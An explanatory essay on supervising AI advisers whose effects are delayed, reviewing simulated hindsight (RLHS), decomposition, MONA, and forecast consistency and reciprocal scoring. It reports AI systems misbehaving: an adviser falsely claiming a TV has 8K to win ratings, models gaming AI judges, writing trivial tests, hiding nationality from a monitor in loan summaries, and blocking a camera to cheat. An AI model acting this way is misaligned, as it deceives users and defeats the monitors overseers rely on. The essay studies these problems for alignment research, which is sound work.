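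To measure the results, Liang and colleagues also calculated each customer's true utility, which they did not use in training. This utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the item lacks the required feature. If the item is suitable and price matters, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. If price doesn't matter, any suitable item scores 1.

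In one example, the customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have it, at $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but the adviser's information doesn't give its resolution.

| Decision | True utility |
|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0 |
| Buy A | 1,438 / 1,860 ≈ 0.77 |
| Buy B, if it turns out not to have 8K | −1 |
| Buy C | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |

The adviser trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The adviser trained with hindsight recommended C.

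### Satisfaction against true utility

The first version of *RLHS*, from January 2025, gives average results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to a range of −1 to 1. Full hindsight reveals all of the outcome information, while partial hindsight reveals only some of it, such as what a buyer learns about the item they bought.

| Feedback in training | Rating (PPO) | True utility (PPO) | Rating (DPO) | True utility (DPO) |
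|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Customers of the adviser trained on immediate feedback would have been better off buying nothing, yet they gave it nearly perfect ratings. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have picked the worst adviser in the table. Partial hindsight brought most of the improvement, but in these simulations it also lowered satisfaction from 0.97 to 0.41, or from about 4.9 to about 3.8 on the original five-point scale.

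Liang and colleagues published the final version in July 2026. It covers two more settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, where they report that hindsight also improved on RLHF. In all three settings, the customer picks from a short list, and each option either has the wanted feature or lacks it.

In the shopping setting, 200 people also played the customer, using Llama-3-8B advisers trained with DPO. Half used the adviser trained on immediate feedback, and half used the one trained on partial hindsight. Each person rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

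| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two advisers' first ratings were almost the same, so honest advice barely reduced satisfaction among real people. The differences in the other rows are large and statistically significant. However, participants could ask only set questions, and they read chatbot replies generated in advance for ten shopping scenarios, so the study is closer to a test of ten conversations than of 200. Participants who bought nothing also learned nothing further, so their second rating could not reflect whether an adviser had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

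Liang and colleagues checked their simulated evaluator against people in another ten scenarios, with 30 participants each. Its preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's in 95% of cases. This supports using a language model to imitate shoppers, whose reactions to a missing feature are easy to predict.

The effects of training also carried over to tasks unrelated to shopping. The benchmark results for Llama-3-8B include these:

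| Benchmark measure | Original model | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting invented answers (HaluEval, higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Average accuracy on hallucination tasks (TrustLLM, higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Answers that shift with the user's preferences (TrustLLM, lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusing to reveal private data (TrustLLM, higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

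On HaluEval, a task with yes-or-no answers, the model trained on immediate feedback did no better than chance. The model trained on hindsight feedback mostly avoided this damage and made modest gains over the original model. None of these benchmarks tests whether the model's advice leads to good outcomes.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues go further and claim that simulated hindsight helps even if the simulation is inaccurate. They reason that the simulator's errors do not depend on what the adviser writes, so the adviser has nothing to gain from trying to influence them. Developers can keep the errors independent of the adviser's writing by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator can even be a copy of the adviser, but developers would have to freeze that copy so that training the adviser does not change it too.

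One experiment tested the claim by replacing the 70B world model with the adviser's own 7B model, which simulated outcomes less accurately. True utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback, so moderate simulation errors did not ruin the method.

It is less clear how much error the main experiments involved. The first version of the paper says the system provides "ground truth information about the outcome" after the customer decides. Later versions say a world model without privileged information simulates the outcome, but their main figures are identical to those in the first version. The main results may therefore show the benefit of accurate hindsight more than the benefit of simulated hindsight.

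The argument about independent errors also covers fewer cases than it seems to. In the television example, the simulator used a 30% chance of 8K resolution. Suppose that figure is right, but another simulator uses 60%. The purchase then has a simulated value of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, which beats buying nothing, although its real expected value is still −0.40. Training again rewards the false assurance, because it leads the customer to buy. The adviser cannot influence the simulator, but it can still mislead the customer into a choice that the simulator overvalues.

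The method therefore ensures that the adviser gains nothing by making an outcome sound better than the simulator predicts. Whether it rewards honesty depends on whether the simulator ranks the user's options correctly. As with an evaluator's ratings, consistent errors are the most dangerous, because if the simulator always overrates the same kind of product or policy, the adviser learns to recommend it.

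Even the protection against persuasion is incomplete, because the evaluator reads the conversation as well as the outcome, and could rate a charming adviser less harshly after a bad purchase.

### Longer horizons and whole societies

A television's buyer learns almost everything that matters once it is delivered, but most policies take longer. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on how much a limited period of hindsight can miss, assuming that the evaluator sees true outcomes for N steps. If γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, the error in comparing two advisers is at most a fraction

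γ^(N+1)

of the largest possible difference between them. Take yearly steps and a γ of 0.95. Five years of hindsight leave up to 0.95^6, or 74%, of that difference unseen, and thirty years leave up to 20%. If people care more about the distant future, with a γ of 0.99, thirty years still leave up to 73%. These are worst cases, but they explain why a short simulation is safe for a purchase and not for a climate policy. A longer simulation reduces this error but gives the simulator more chances to go wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with many stages will need forms of simulation that adapt to the context.

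Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attempted something closer to the policy case in *Beyond Reactive Safety*. Their system takes a model's advice and prompts a language model to predict what events could follow, then what could follow those, and so on. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and timescale, from days to years. For the most important events, it identifies affected groups, such as small business owners or rural communities, and writes feedback from their point of view. The original model uses this feedback to revise its advice, and the researchers can then train it to prefer the revised version.

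On three safety benchmarks, with a 13-billion-parameter model as adviser, GPT-4o preferred the advice revised after simulation to that from a method in which several models discuss their answers in 92%, 76% and 54% of cases, with some ties. Sun and colleagues also wrote a prompt based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, without names or dates. The model at first helped design software that would detect an emissions test and temporarily change the engine's performance. After the simulation predicted official investigations and public outcry, the model advised against the plan.

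These results show that prompting a model to think about consequences can make its advice more cautious, but not that the predicted consequences were right, because GPT-4o judged the text and no one waited for outcomes. The Volkswagen case is also weak evidence, since a model that has read about the scandal could recognize it without the name. Of the errors Sun and colleagues found in the simulated chains, 71.6% were causal, meaning one event did not plausibly lead to the next. They also concede that the system doesn't model uncertainty about which path events will take.

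This system also differs from RLHS in that its event model starts from the advice itself, so the wording can influence the forecast. An adviser trained against it for a long time might learn to describe a risky plan in words that produce reassuring predictions, which would remove the independence that Liang and colleagues rely on.

### Training repeatedly against one simulator

An adviser that trains against the same simulator thousands of times has many chances to find the simulator's weaknesses, and a test against that simulator may not detect that it has. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained software agents to serve customers simulated by DeepSeek-V3.2, then tested them with customers simulated by the same model. The test therefore could not show whether the agents had learned to exploit quirks of that model.

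Such exploits have appeared in research on simulated conversation. In *OdysSim* (2026), a model playing a character in a social situation learned to insert remarks aimed at the AI judge, such as a claim that the relationship deserved a perfect score. Detecting and penalizing such tricks cut their rate from 20–25% to almost zero. When judges subtracted points for mistakes, the model wrote short, generic replies that contained little to check. An AI policy adviser could similarly make its recommendations too vague for any simulation to count against them.

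Removing one exploit may also lead to another. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge wrote overlong replies and repeated earlier parts of the conversation. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of this but introduced new exploits. All of the exploits worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a much stronger judge that was not used in training. Developers of a policy adviser could keep one simulator out of training and check whether the adviser's apparent gains also appear in that simulator.

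Updating the training signal can help too. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes simulated users trained to fool a discriminator, a model trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones. When the researchers trained the discriminator only once, the simulated users exploited its flaws and became less natural. Retraining it as the simulated users changed prevented this. But the discriminator could learn from real conversations, and there is no comparable set of real outcomes for a policy still under discussion.

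### A policy on which simulators disagree

Suppose an AI system advises a government on two carbon taxes. Tax A is high and has no charge on imports, while tax B is lower and includes one. Simulator X assumes that firms will stay and reduce their emissions. Simulator Y assumes that many will move production abroad. Their estimates of the net benefit, on an arbitrary scale, are as follows:

| | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
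|---|---|---|
| Tax A | 4 | −1 |
| Tax B | 1 | 1 |

If developers use only X, training rewards the adviser for leading officials to choose A. It can do this by saying little about the risk that firms will leave, since officials who worry about that risk may prefer B. If Y is right, the adviser has learned to hide the decisive fact. If developers use only Y, it learns to steer officials towards B, perhaps by exaggerating the same risk.

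If the simulators' scores are averaged, which tax scores higher depends on the weight each simulator gets. If X has weight p and Y has weight 1 − p, tax A scores 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, which exceeds tax B's score of 1 whenever p is above 0.4. Someone has to choose p, and there may be no evidence that favours 0.5 over 0.3. In shopping, developers could deliver some televisions to find out which simulator is better, but for a new thirty-year tax they could compare the simulators only on past policies.

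Simulated hindsight could still be useful if developers did not reduce it to a single outcome. An evaluator could see both simulations and reward the adviser for telling officials what the choice depends on, which here is whether firms will move. This would discourage the adviser from concealing the disagreement between the simulations. But part of the original problem would return, because the evaluator would again be judging an explanation instead of an outcome. If both simulators omit the same effect, their agreement would also give the evaluator false confidence.

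Another difficulty is that firms and voters may read a government's advice and act on it, whereas a customer's conversation with a chatbot doesn't change the television being discussed. A confident forecast that a tax will last could persuade firms to invest in cleaner factories, which would help the tax succeed. A simulator must be given the advice to capture this effect, but the wording could then bias its results.

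## Judging steps instead of outcomes

Simulated hindsight still depends on predicting the final outcome. In two other approaches, the evaluator judges the work itself, in pieces small enough to understand. One splits a difficult judgement into easier questions and combines the answers. The other rewards an AI system for each step it takes, according to how promising the step looks at the time.

### Splitting a hard question

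Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, consider the task of comparing two designs for a public transit system. People may judge such designs badly, and developers who wanted to train a model on real results would have to wait ten years for new data. Their proposed method, iterated amplification, works like this:

1. A person takes a question and breaks it into subquestions, such as which design costs less and which serves more people.
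2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly.
5. The improved model answers the subquestions in the next round.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. Nobody supplies the correct answer to a hard question. How the person divides questions and combines answers defines what a good answer is, including value judgements such as how much extra cost a shorter journey is worth.

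Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computational puzzles. In one, the model saw a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after dozens of shuffles. Sixteen shuffles are the same as eight shuffles done twice, so a question about many shuffles can be split repeatedly into questions about half as many, until each covers a single shuffle and the rule answers it directly. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though with about twice as much computation per question. Depending on the puzzle, it needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the procedure that split the questions, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

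However, a short program split the puzzles in these experiments, and every puzzle could be split exactly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split real tasks this way.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to the reward models used in RLHF. In recursive reward modelling, developers first train AI assistants on narrow tasks that people can judge unaided. The assistants then help people evaluate a more capable system. That system can in turn help people evaluate the next one. For example, someone rating a novel written by AI could rely on one assistant's summary of the plot and another's notes on the characters. Leike and colleagues hope to extend this to tasks with delayed effects, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

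They warn that the breakdown has to be exhaustive. If the evaluator forgets to assess one aspect of the result, training may push that aspect in any direction. One suggestion is to have a second AI agent criticize the breakdown and point out what it omits. They leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants would lead to larger ones at the next level.

### Summaries of summaries

In 2021, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested decomposition on a realistic task by training versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The books were mostly novels and averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into sections, and the model summarized each section. It then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. Each summary was roughly five to ten times shorter than the text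 it summarized.

Evaluators wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at different levels. They judged each summary only against the text the model had just condensed, so they could supervise the summary of a whole book without reading it. Wu and colleagues estimate that judgements from people who had read the books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

Wu and colleagues tested whether these local judgements had produced good summaries of whole books, using 40 popular books published in 2020 that the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's summaries and the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, and some human summaries received the same scores. But on average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

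Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because mistakes and omissions accumulated from level to level. If each level kept an important detail 80% of the time, only 51% of those details would survive three levels. Adding feedback from the higher levels didn't solve this. A model trained only on the first group of sections and the summary that joined them did about as well as one trained on the full tree.

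Some errors came from missing context. The model was given only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, in which someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and it reported a proposal of marriage. Information spread thinly through a book is a more basic difficulty. Wu and colleagues give the example of small hints of growing love or resentment, each too minor to include in a section's summary even if the feeling is a main theme of the book. Evaluators could therefore approve every section's summary and still end up with a book summary that leaves the theme out.

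### Two safe measures and an unsafe plan

Decomposition can also miss systemic effects. Suppose an AI system drafts a development plan for a river valley, and the river's fish will die if the water warms by more than 3 °C. One measure diverts half of the summer flow to farms. The remaining water is shallower, so the sun heats it faster, and the river warms by 1 °C. Another measure lets a new power plant release warm cooling water into the river, which adds 1.5 °C at the normal flow.

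An evaluator who asks about each measure separately will approve both. Adding the two answers gives 2.5 °C, which is also below the limit. But the same heat warms half as much water by twice as much, so after the diversion the power plant adds 3 °C instead of 1.5 °C. If a is 1 when the valley adopts the irrigation scheme and 0 when it doesn't, and b does the same for the power plant, the warming in degrees is

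1.0a + 1.5b + 1.5ab

The last term is the interaction, which is zero unless the valley adopts both measures.

| Measures adopted | Warming | Within the 3 °C limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation only | 1.0 °C | Yes |
| Power plant only | 1.5 °C | Yes |
| Both, adding the separate answers | 2.5 °C | Yes |
| Both, with the interaction | 4.0 °C | No |

One more subquestion would have revealed the problem: how much will the power plant warm the river once irrigation has taken half the water? Anyone able to answer the original question about the plant could answer this one too, so the difficulty is in thinking to ask it.

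A plan with 20 measures has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so an evaluator would struggle to ask about every combination. Even a complete list of combinations would leave out interactions with things outside the plan, such as a dam that a neighbouring country builds upstream.

The critic that Leike and colleagues suggest, or an opponent in a debate, would probably point out this interaction because the physics is well known, but would probably miss one that nobody has studied. Iterated amplification could even make the omission permanent. If the person never asks the extra question, the combined answer is 2.5 °C, and developers train the model to give it. The method is meant for tasks with no outside measure of success, so nothing in training would correct the error.

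### Trusting a process

Stuhlmüller and Byun made a more general case for judging the work instead of its results in a 2022 post for Ought, a research organization that was building an AI research assistant. They contrast systems trained on final results with systems built from steps that people understand and supervise directly. Their main practical argument is that results are expensive or impossible to collect for many important tasks, such as government policy and forecasts over several decades, so developers who rely on results will make AI better at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, than at long-term planning. They also argue that judging the process would remove the incentive to game measures of results.

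"Supervise Process, not Outcomes" gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of something people trusted before seeing the results. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. The example is less reassuring for policy, because engineers can test a telescope's parts on the ground, but a government has no comparable way to test how voters and firms will react.

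Supervising the process may also be hard to sustain. In Ought's post, Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system towards a final measure will almost always improve that measure. This training also changes what the individual steps do, until people can no longer understand them separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that a system of understandable parts could reject such changes by itself. A reader replied that the people maintaining the system would face strong pressure to make the changes anyway.

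### MONA: approval without later rewards

Even when evaluators judge every step, a model may learn to use an early step to make later rewards easier to earn. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) is a training method meant to prevent this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed it at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model to maximize its rewards over a whole task:

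r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA adjusts it to maximize only

r₁ + a₁

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two steps, and γ again sets how much later rewards count. a₁ is the evaluator's approval, an estimate of how much the current step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The evaluator must make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The model can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that look promising to the evaluator.

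Camera Dropbox, a small grid world used to test MONA, shows how it differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. The model earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the model can block the camera with one box and then score with both. If the honest route takes 10 steps and the cheating route takes 30, then with γ = 1 the honest route earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the cheating route earns 2 − 0.30 = 1.70, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours cheating. Under MONA, the step that blocks the camera loses 0.01 and gets no credit for the second box. It also earns little approval, because blocking the camera doesn't help to deliver one box.

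In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, says "process supervision" now usually means rewarding each step while still training the model to maximize the total reward. The model therefore still has an incentive to set up later rewards. The book experiment was closer to MONA, because Wu and colleagues did not pass rewards from one summary to another.

### Three tests of MONA

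The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. Farquhar and colleagues gave the model the same rewards under both methods, so the only difference was whether the reward for the second step could influence the first step.

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward if the code passed them. Another language model checked that the tests were correct, but was not told to check that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. It earned high rewards but did badly on better, hidden tests. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

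In the other, the model summarized a loan application, then used only the summary to approve or reject the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored almost perfectly without mentioning nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in its wording, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. According to a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, the model trained with MONA reached about 70%, the best possible score without using nationality.

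These results clearly show that ignoring later rewards helps, but they are weaker evidence about the value of approval. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid the information. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training. Lindner suspects that MONA worked in the programming test mainly because the model checking the tests slightly favored thorough ones, without being told to. He told Filan that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them.

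MONA also leaves the model free to cheat within a single step. In the programming test, the model sometimes wrote code that just listed the expected answer for each test. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this by penalizing long code, and they argue that such cheating is easier to detect than a plan spread over many steps. But a model advising on policy can write a misleading memo in one step, and MONA would not stop it from learning to do so.

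How the evaluator decides what to approve also matters. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model complete the task and based approval on the copy's decision. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. Approval based on simulated outcomes carries a similar risk if the simulator reproduces the conditions that reward cheating.

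### Good plans that nobody recognizes

MONA's main drawback is that a good plan goes unrewarded if the evaluator fails to see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but later turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it, because human evaluators would probably not have approved it in advance.

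Lindner replies that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. He often recognizes an excellent research proposal that he could not have thought of himself, so he expects his approval could train a model to do better research than he does. A team of experts who debated each step could recognize more good plans than one person. He claims that MONA could produce systems well above human level with less risk than ordinary reinforcement learning, but not that it would match the best possible results of that method.

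Filan thinks even move 37 may be a less serious problem than it seems, since Lee thought hard about the move and commentators soon began to understand it. He proposes training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. Go would make a clean test because the final score shows who is right. Lindner's own example is less useful for policy. Researchers eventually find out which proposals worked, which presumably helps them judge later ones, but an official who approves thirty-year policies may never get that feedback.

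Filan also describes how partial foresight could do harm. Suppose an AI system sets up a company structure that will make large profits through fraud. An evaluator who foresees only the profits will approve this first step towards the fraud, whereas one who foresees both will object, and one who foresees neither has no reason to approve it. Lindner thinks a person who thinks the plan through is unlikely to foresee the profits but miss the fraud, but accepts that this could happen if the approval came from a prediction market, where people bet on results. Policy evaluators could easily foresee only the benefits, because a model of the economy may predict growth without predicting the damage that growth will do.

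### When a model has to learn the approval

For the camera experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated ideal approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. Real evaluators' approval would be less accurate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal approval with approval learned from examples. One small model estimated how likely a step was to belong to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The table compares Heath's best run with the original results for a neural network.

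| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the model never cheated, but it also rarely completed the task. Heath points out that a model that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating may reflect weak training instead of good supervision. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the settings Heath tried had only one run each. More training might produce a competent and honest model, or the cheating might return. For now, MONA's best results depend on approval based on already knowing how to do the task well.

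### Approving a policy step by step

MONA would do little to prevent the harm in the river valley. It removes a model's incentive to set up a harmful combination to get a later reward, but the irrigation scheme and the power plant became harmful together without any such incentive. An evaluator who approved the irrigation scheme first would have a second chance to notice the interaction when reviewing the power plant, if they considered the plant alongside what had already been done in the valley.

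Lindner recommends using the largest step within which a model could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not recover from. A city can do this by changing the traffic lights in one district and waiting a month. This is much harder for a planetary-scale decision, because a small first step may reveal almost nothing about the full programme and a large one may be impossible to undo.

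With approval, training doesn't have to wait for the outcome. But to approve the first step of a thirty-year policy, the evaluator has to estimate where it will lead over those thirty years. MONA can keep the model from pursuing plans the evaluator doesn't understand, but it cannot make the evaluator's estimate more accurate.

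## Forecasts that cannot be scored for decades

An evaluator who approves the first step of a thirty-year policy is making a forecast, and so is a simulator that predicts what a carbon tax will do. Scoring forecasts against outcomes is a good way to find out whose are accurate, but it works only once the outcomes are known. For outcomes decades away, researchers have tried checking whether a forecaster's answers contradict each other, paying forecasters to predict what other skilled forecasters will say, and measuring early indicators that track the later outcome.

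### What a score needs

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a country will adopt a carbon tax by the end of next year. The Brier score, which the debate studies used to check judges' confidence, squares the gap between forecast and result, so lower is better. If the country adopts the tax, the score is

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

and if it doesn't, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. The rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes in the 80% expects an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 from saying so. Claiming certainty would give 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. Developers could therefore train a model on Brier scores, and it would gain nothing by exaggerating.

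A forecast about 2060 can't be scored until 2060, which is too late to help train or approve any system in use today. A single outcome also does little to distinguish a forecaster who said 60% from one who said 80%, because both thought the event was more likely than not. Scorers deal with this by averaging over many questions, but questions about 2060 tend to share causes. A major war or a very cheap source of energy would change many of the answers at once, so a hundred such questions provide less information than a hundred unrelated ones. Questions about the effect of a policy, such as a new tax, may never be answered, because people in 2060 will be able to observe the world with the tax or without it, but not both.

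### Betting against a contradiction

Some errors are visible long before the outcome. Imagine an AI system that makes these forecasts about 2060:

- There is a 50% chance that most countries will share a carbon price.
- If they do, there is a 40% chance that warming will be below 2 °C.
- There is a 30% chance of both.

By the rules of probability, the chance of both should be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If the system treats each forecast as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1, a bettor can make money from the mistake:

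| Bet | No shared price | Shared price, 2 °C or more | Shared price, below 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a ticket on "both" for $0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| Buy a ticket on "below 2 °C" for $0.40, with a refund if there is no shared price | 0 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Buy four-tenths of a ticket on "shared price" for $0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The bettor gains ten cents whatever happens, without knowing anything about the climate. Anyone can calculate this gain today, and its size measures how badly the forecasts conflict.

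*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to two OpenAI models of the time. It rated each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. The table gives the share of question sets with a strong contradiction.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
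| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals never fall and sports records never get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities fit together | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The method can also find errors in a system that outperforms every human, such as the chess program Leela Chess Zero. When Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored certain boards in ways that made no difference to the game, the program's estimate of a player's winning chances changed by as much as 69%. A novice could see that at least one of the two estimates was wrong, though not which one.

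For oversight, it matters more whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on questions that resolved by late August 2024, so that they could compare contradictions with Brier scores. Across all the checks, the correlation between contradictions and Brier scores was 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the set of questions and the measure of contradiction. The correlation was highest, at 0.69 to 0.92, for the check on conditional probabilities, the rule that the imaginary system broke. The check on an event and its opposite was much less reliable, with a correlation of about 0.6 on one set of questions and a negative one on the other, where the models that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

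Part of the overall correlation probably reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on a standard test of college-level knowledge also correlated with its Brier score, at 0.38 and 0.55 on the two sets.

The correlation is also weak evidence of what would happen if developers trained on consistency. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its own answers until a bettor could no longer profit from them. Its consistency improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy improved reliably. A forecaster that gives 50% for every question passes several of the checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on these measures could learn to satisfy them without forecasting better, which would be reward hacking.

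A perfectly coherent forecaster can still be wrong. The imaginary system could remove its contradiction by lowering the chance that both events happen to 20%, or by raising the conditional chance to 60%, and there is no logical reason to prefer either change. Forecasts of 90%, 90% and 81% for the same three claims would pass too. Failing a check proves that there is an error somewhere, which is a good reason to reject a forecaster, but passing gives little reason to trust one. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that the checks also don't suit forecasts that can change the outcome they predict, such as a government's forecast that its own tax will last.

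Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 further checks on questions that resolve by 2028. The answers will show whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds over about four years, which is still much shorter than thirty years.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Forecasts can be scored against other people's forecasts, rather than checked for consistency with the same person's other answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to research a question carefully should predict the answer that careful research leads to, which is also their own best estimate of the truth. Forecasters can be paid within days, even if the question is about 2060 or a policy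 that no government will ever adopt.

The incentive to agree does not guarantee careful forecasts. Suppose three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize if all three agree. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million. They could also all say zero without doing any modelling, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues argue that including one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent prevents this, because the others must then match that person's answer to win.

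Private knowledge is another problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other group will not have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But this calculation assumes they search independently. If they all rely on the same few sources, they could all easily miss it.

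To test the incentive, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to predict ten quantities for June 30, such as the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for coming closest to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the group rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for the group rewarded for matching the panel and −0.34 for the control group. Rewarding people for matching the panel worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, although it did slightly worse on a measure based on each person's whole range of estimates. However, the questions resolved within four weeks, and the panel was more accurate than the participants.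 Nobody knows whether any panel would have that advantage on a question about 2060.

A second study by Karger and colleagues shows what happens when forecasters all make the same mistake. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, with and without each of several policies. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. Their combined median forecast without new policies was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was almost 379,000. A forecaster who had correctly predicted 379,000 would probably have earned less for doing so.

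The ranking of policies may still have been sound, since people can misjudge the size of an epidemic but correctly judge which measures would reduce it most. Later research supports parts of the ranking, such as the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gives less support to the forecasters' choice of a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy.

Shared errors would be a greater danger if the forecasters were AI systems. Two copies of one model would predict each other's forecasts almost perfectly, including the mistaken ones, and different models trained on much the same text would probably share many mistakes too.

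### Experts, superforecasters and the year 2100

The largest trial of these ideas on distant questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, answered questions with deadlines from a few years ahead to 2100, including how likely humanity is to die out. The organizers rewarded forecasts through reciprocal scoring, according to the forum post *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

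The participants also had an incentive to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the other participants, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely moved either side. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when feedback is unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried others were about the long run, even though reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting others' forecasts accurately.

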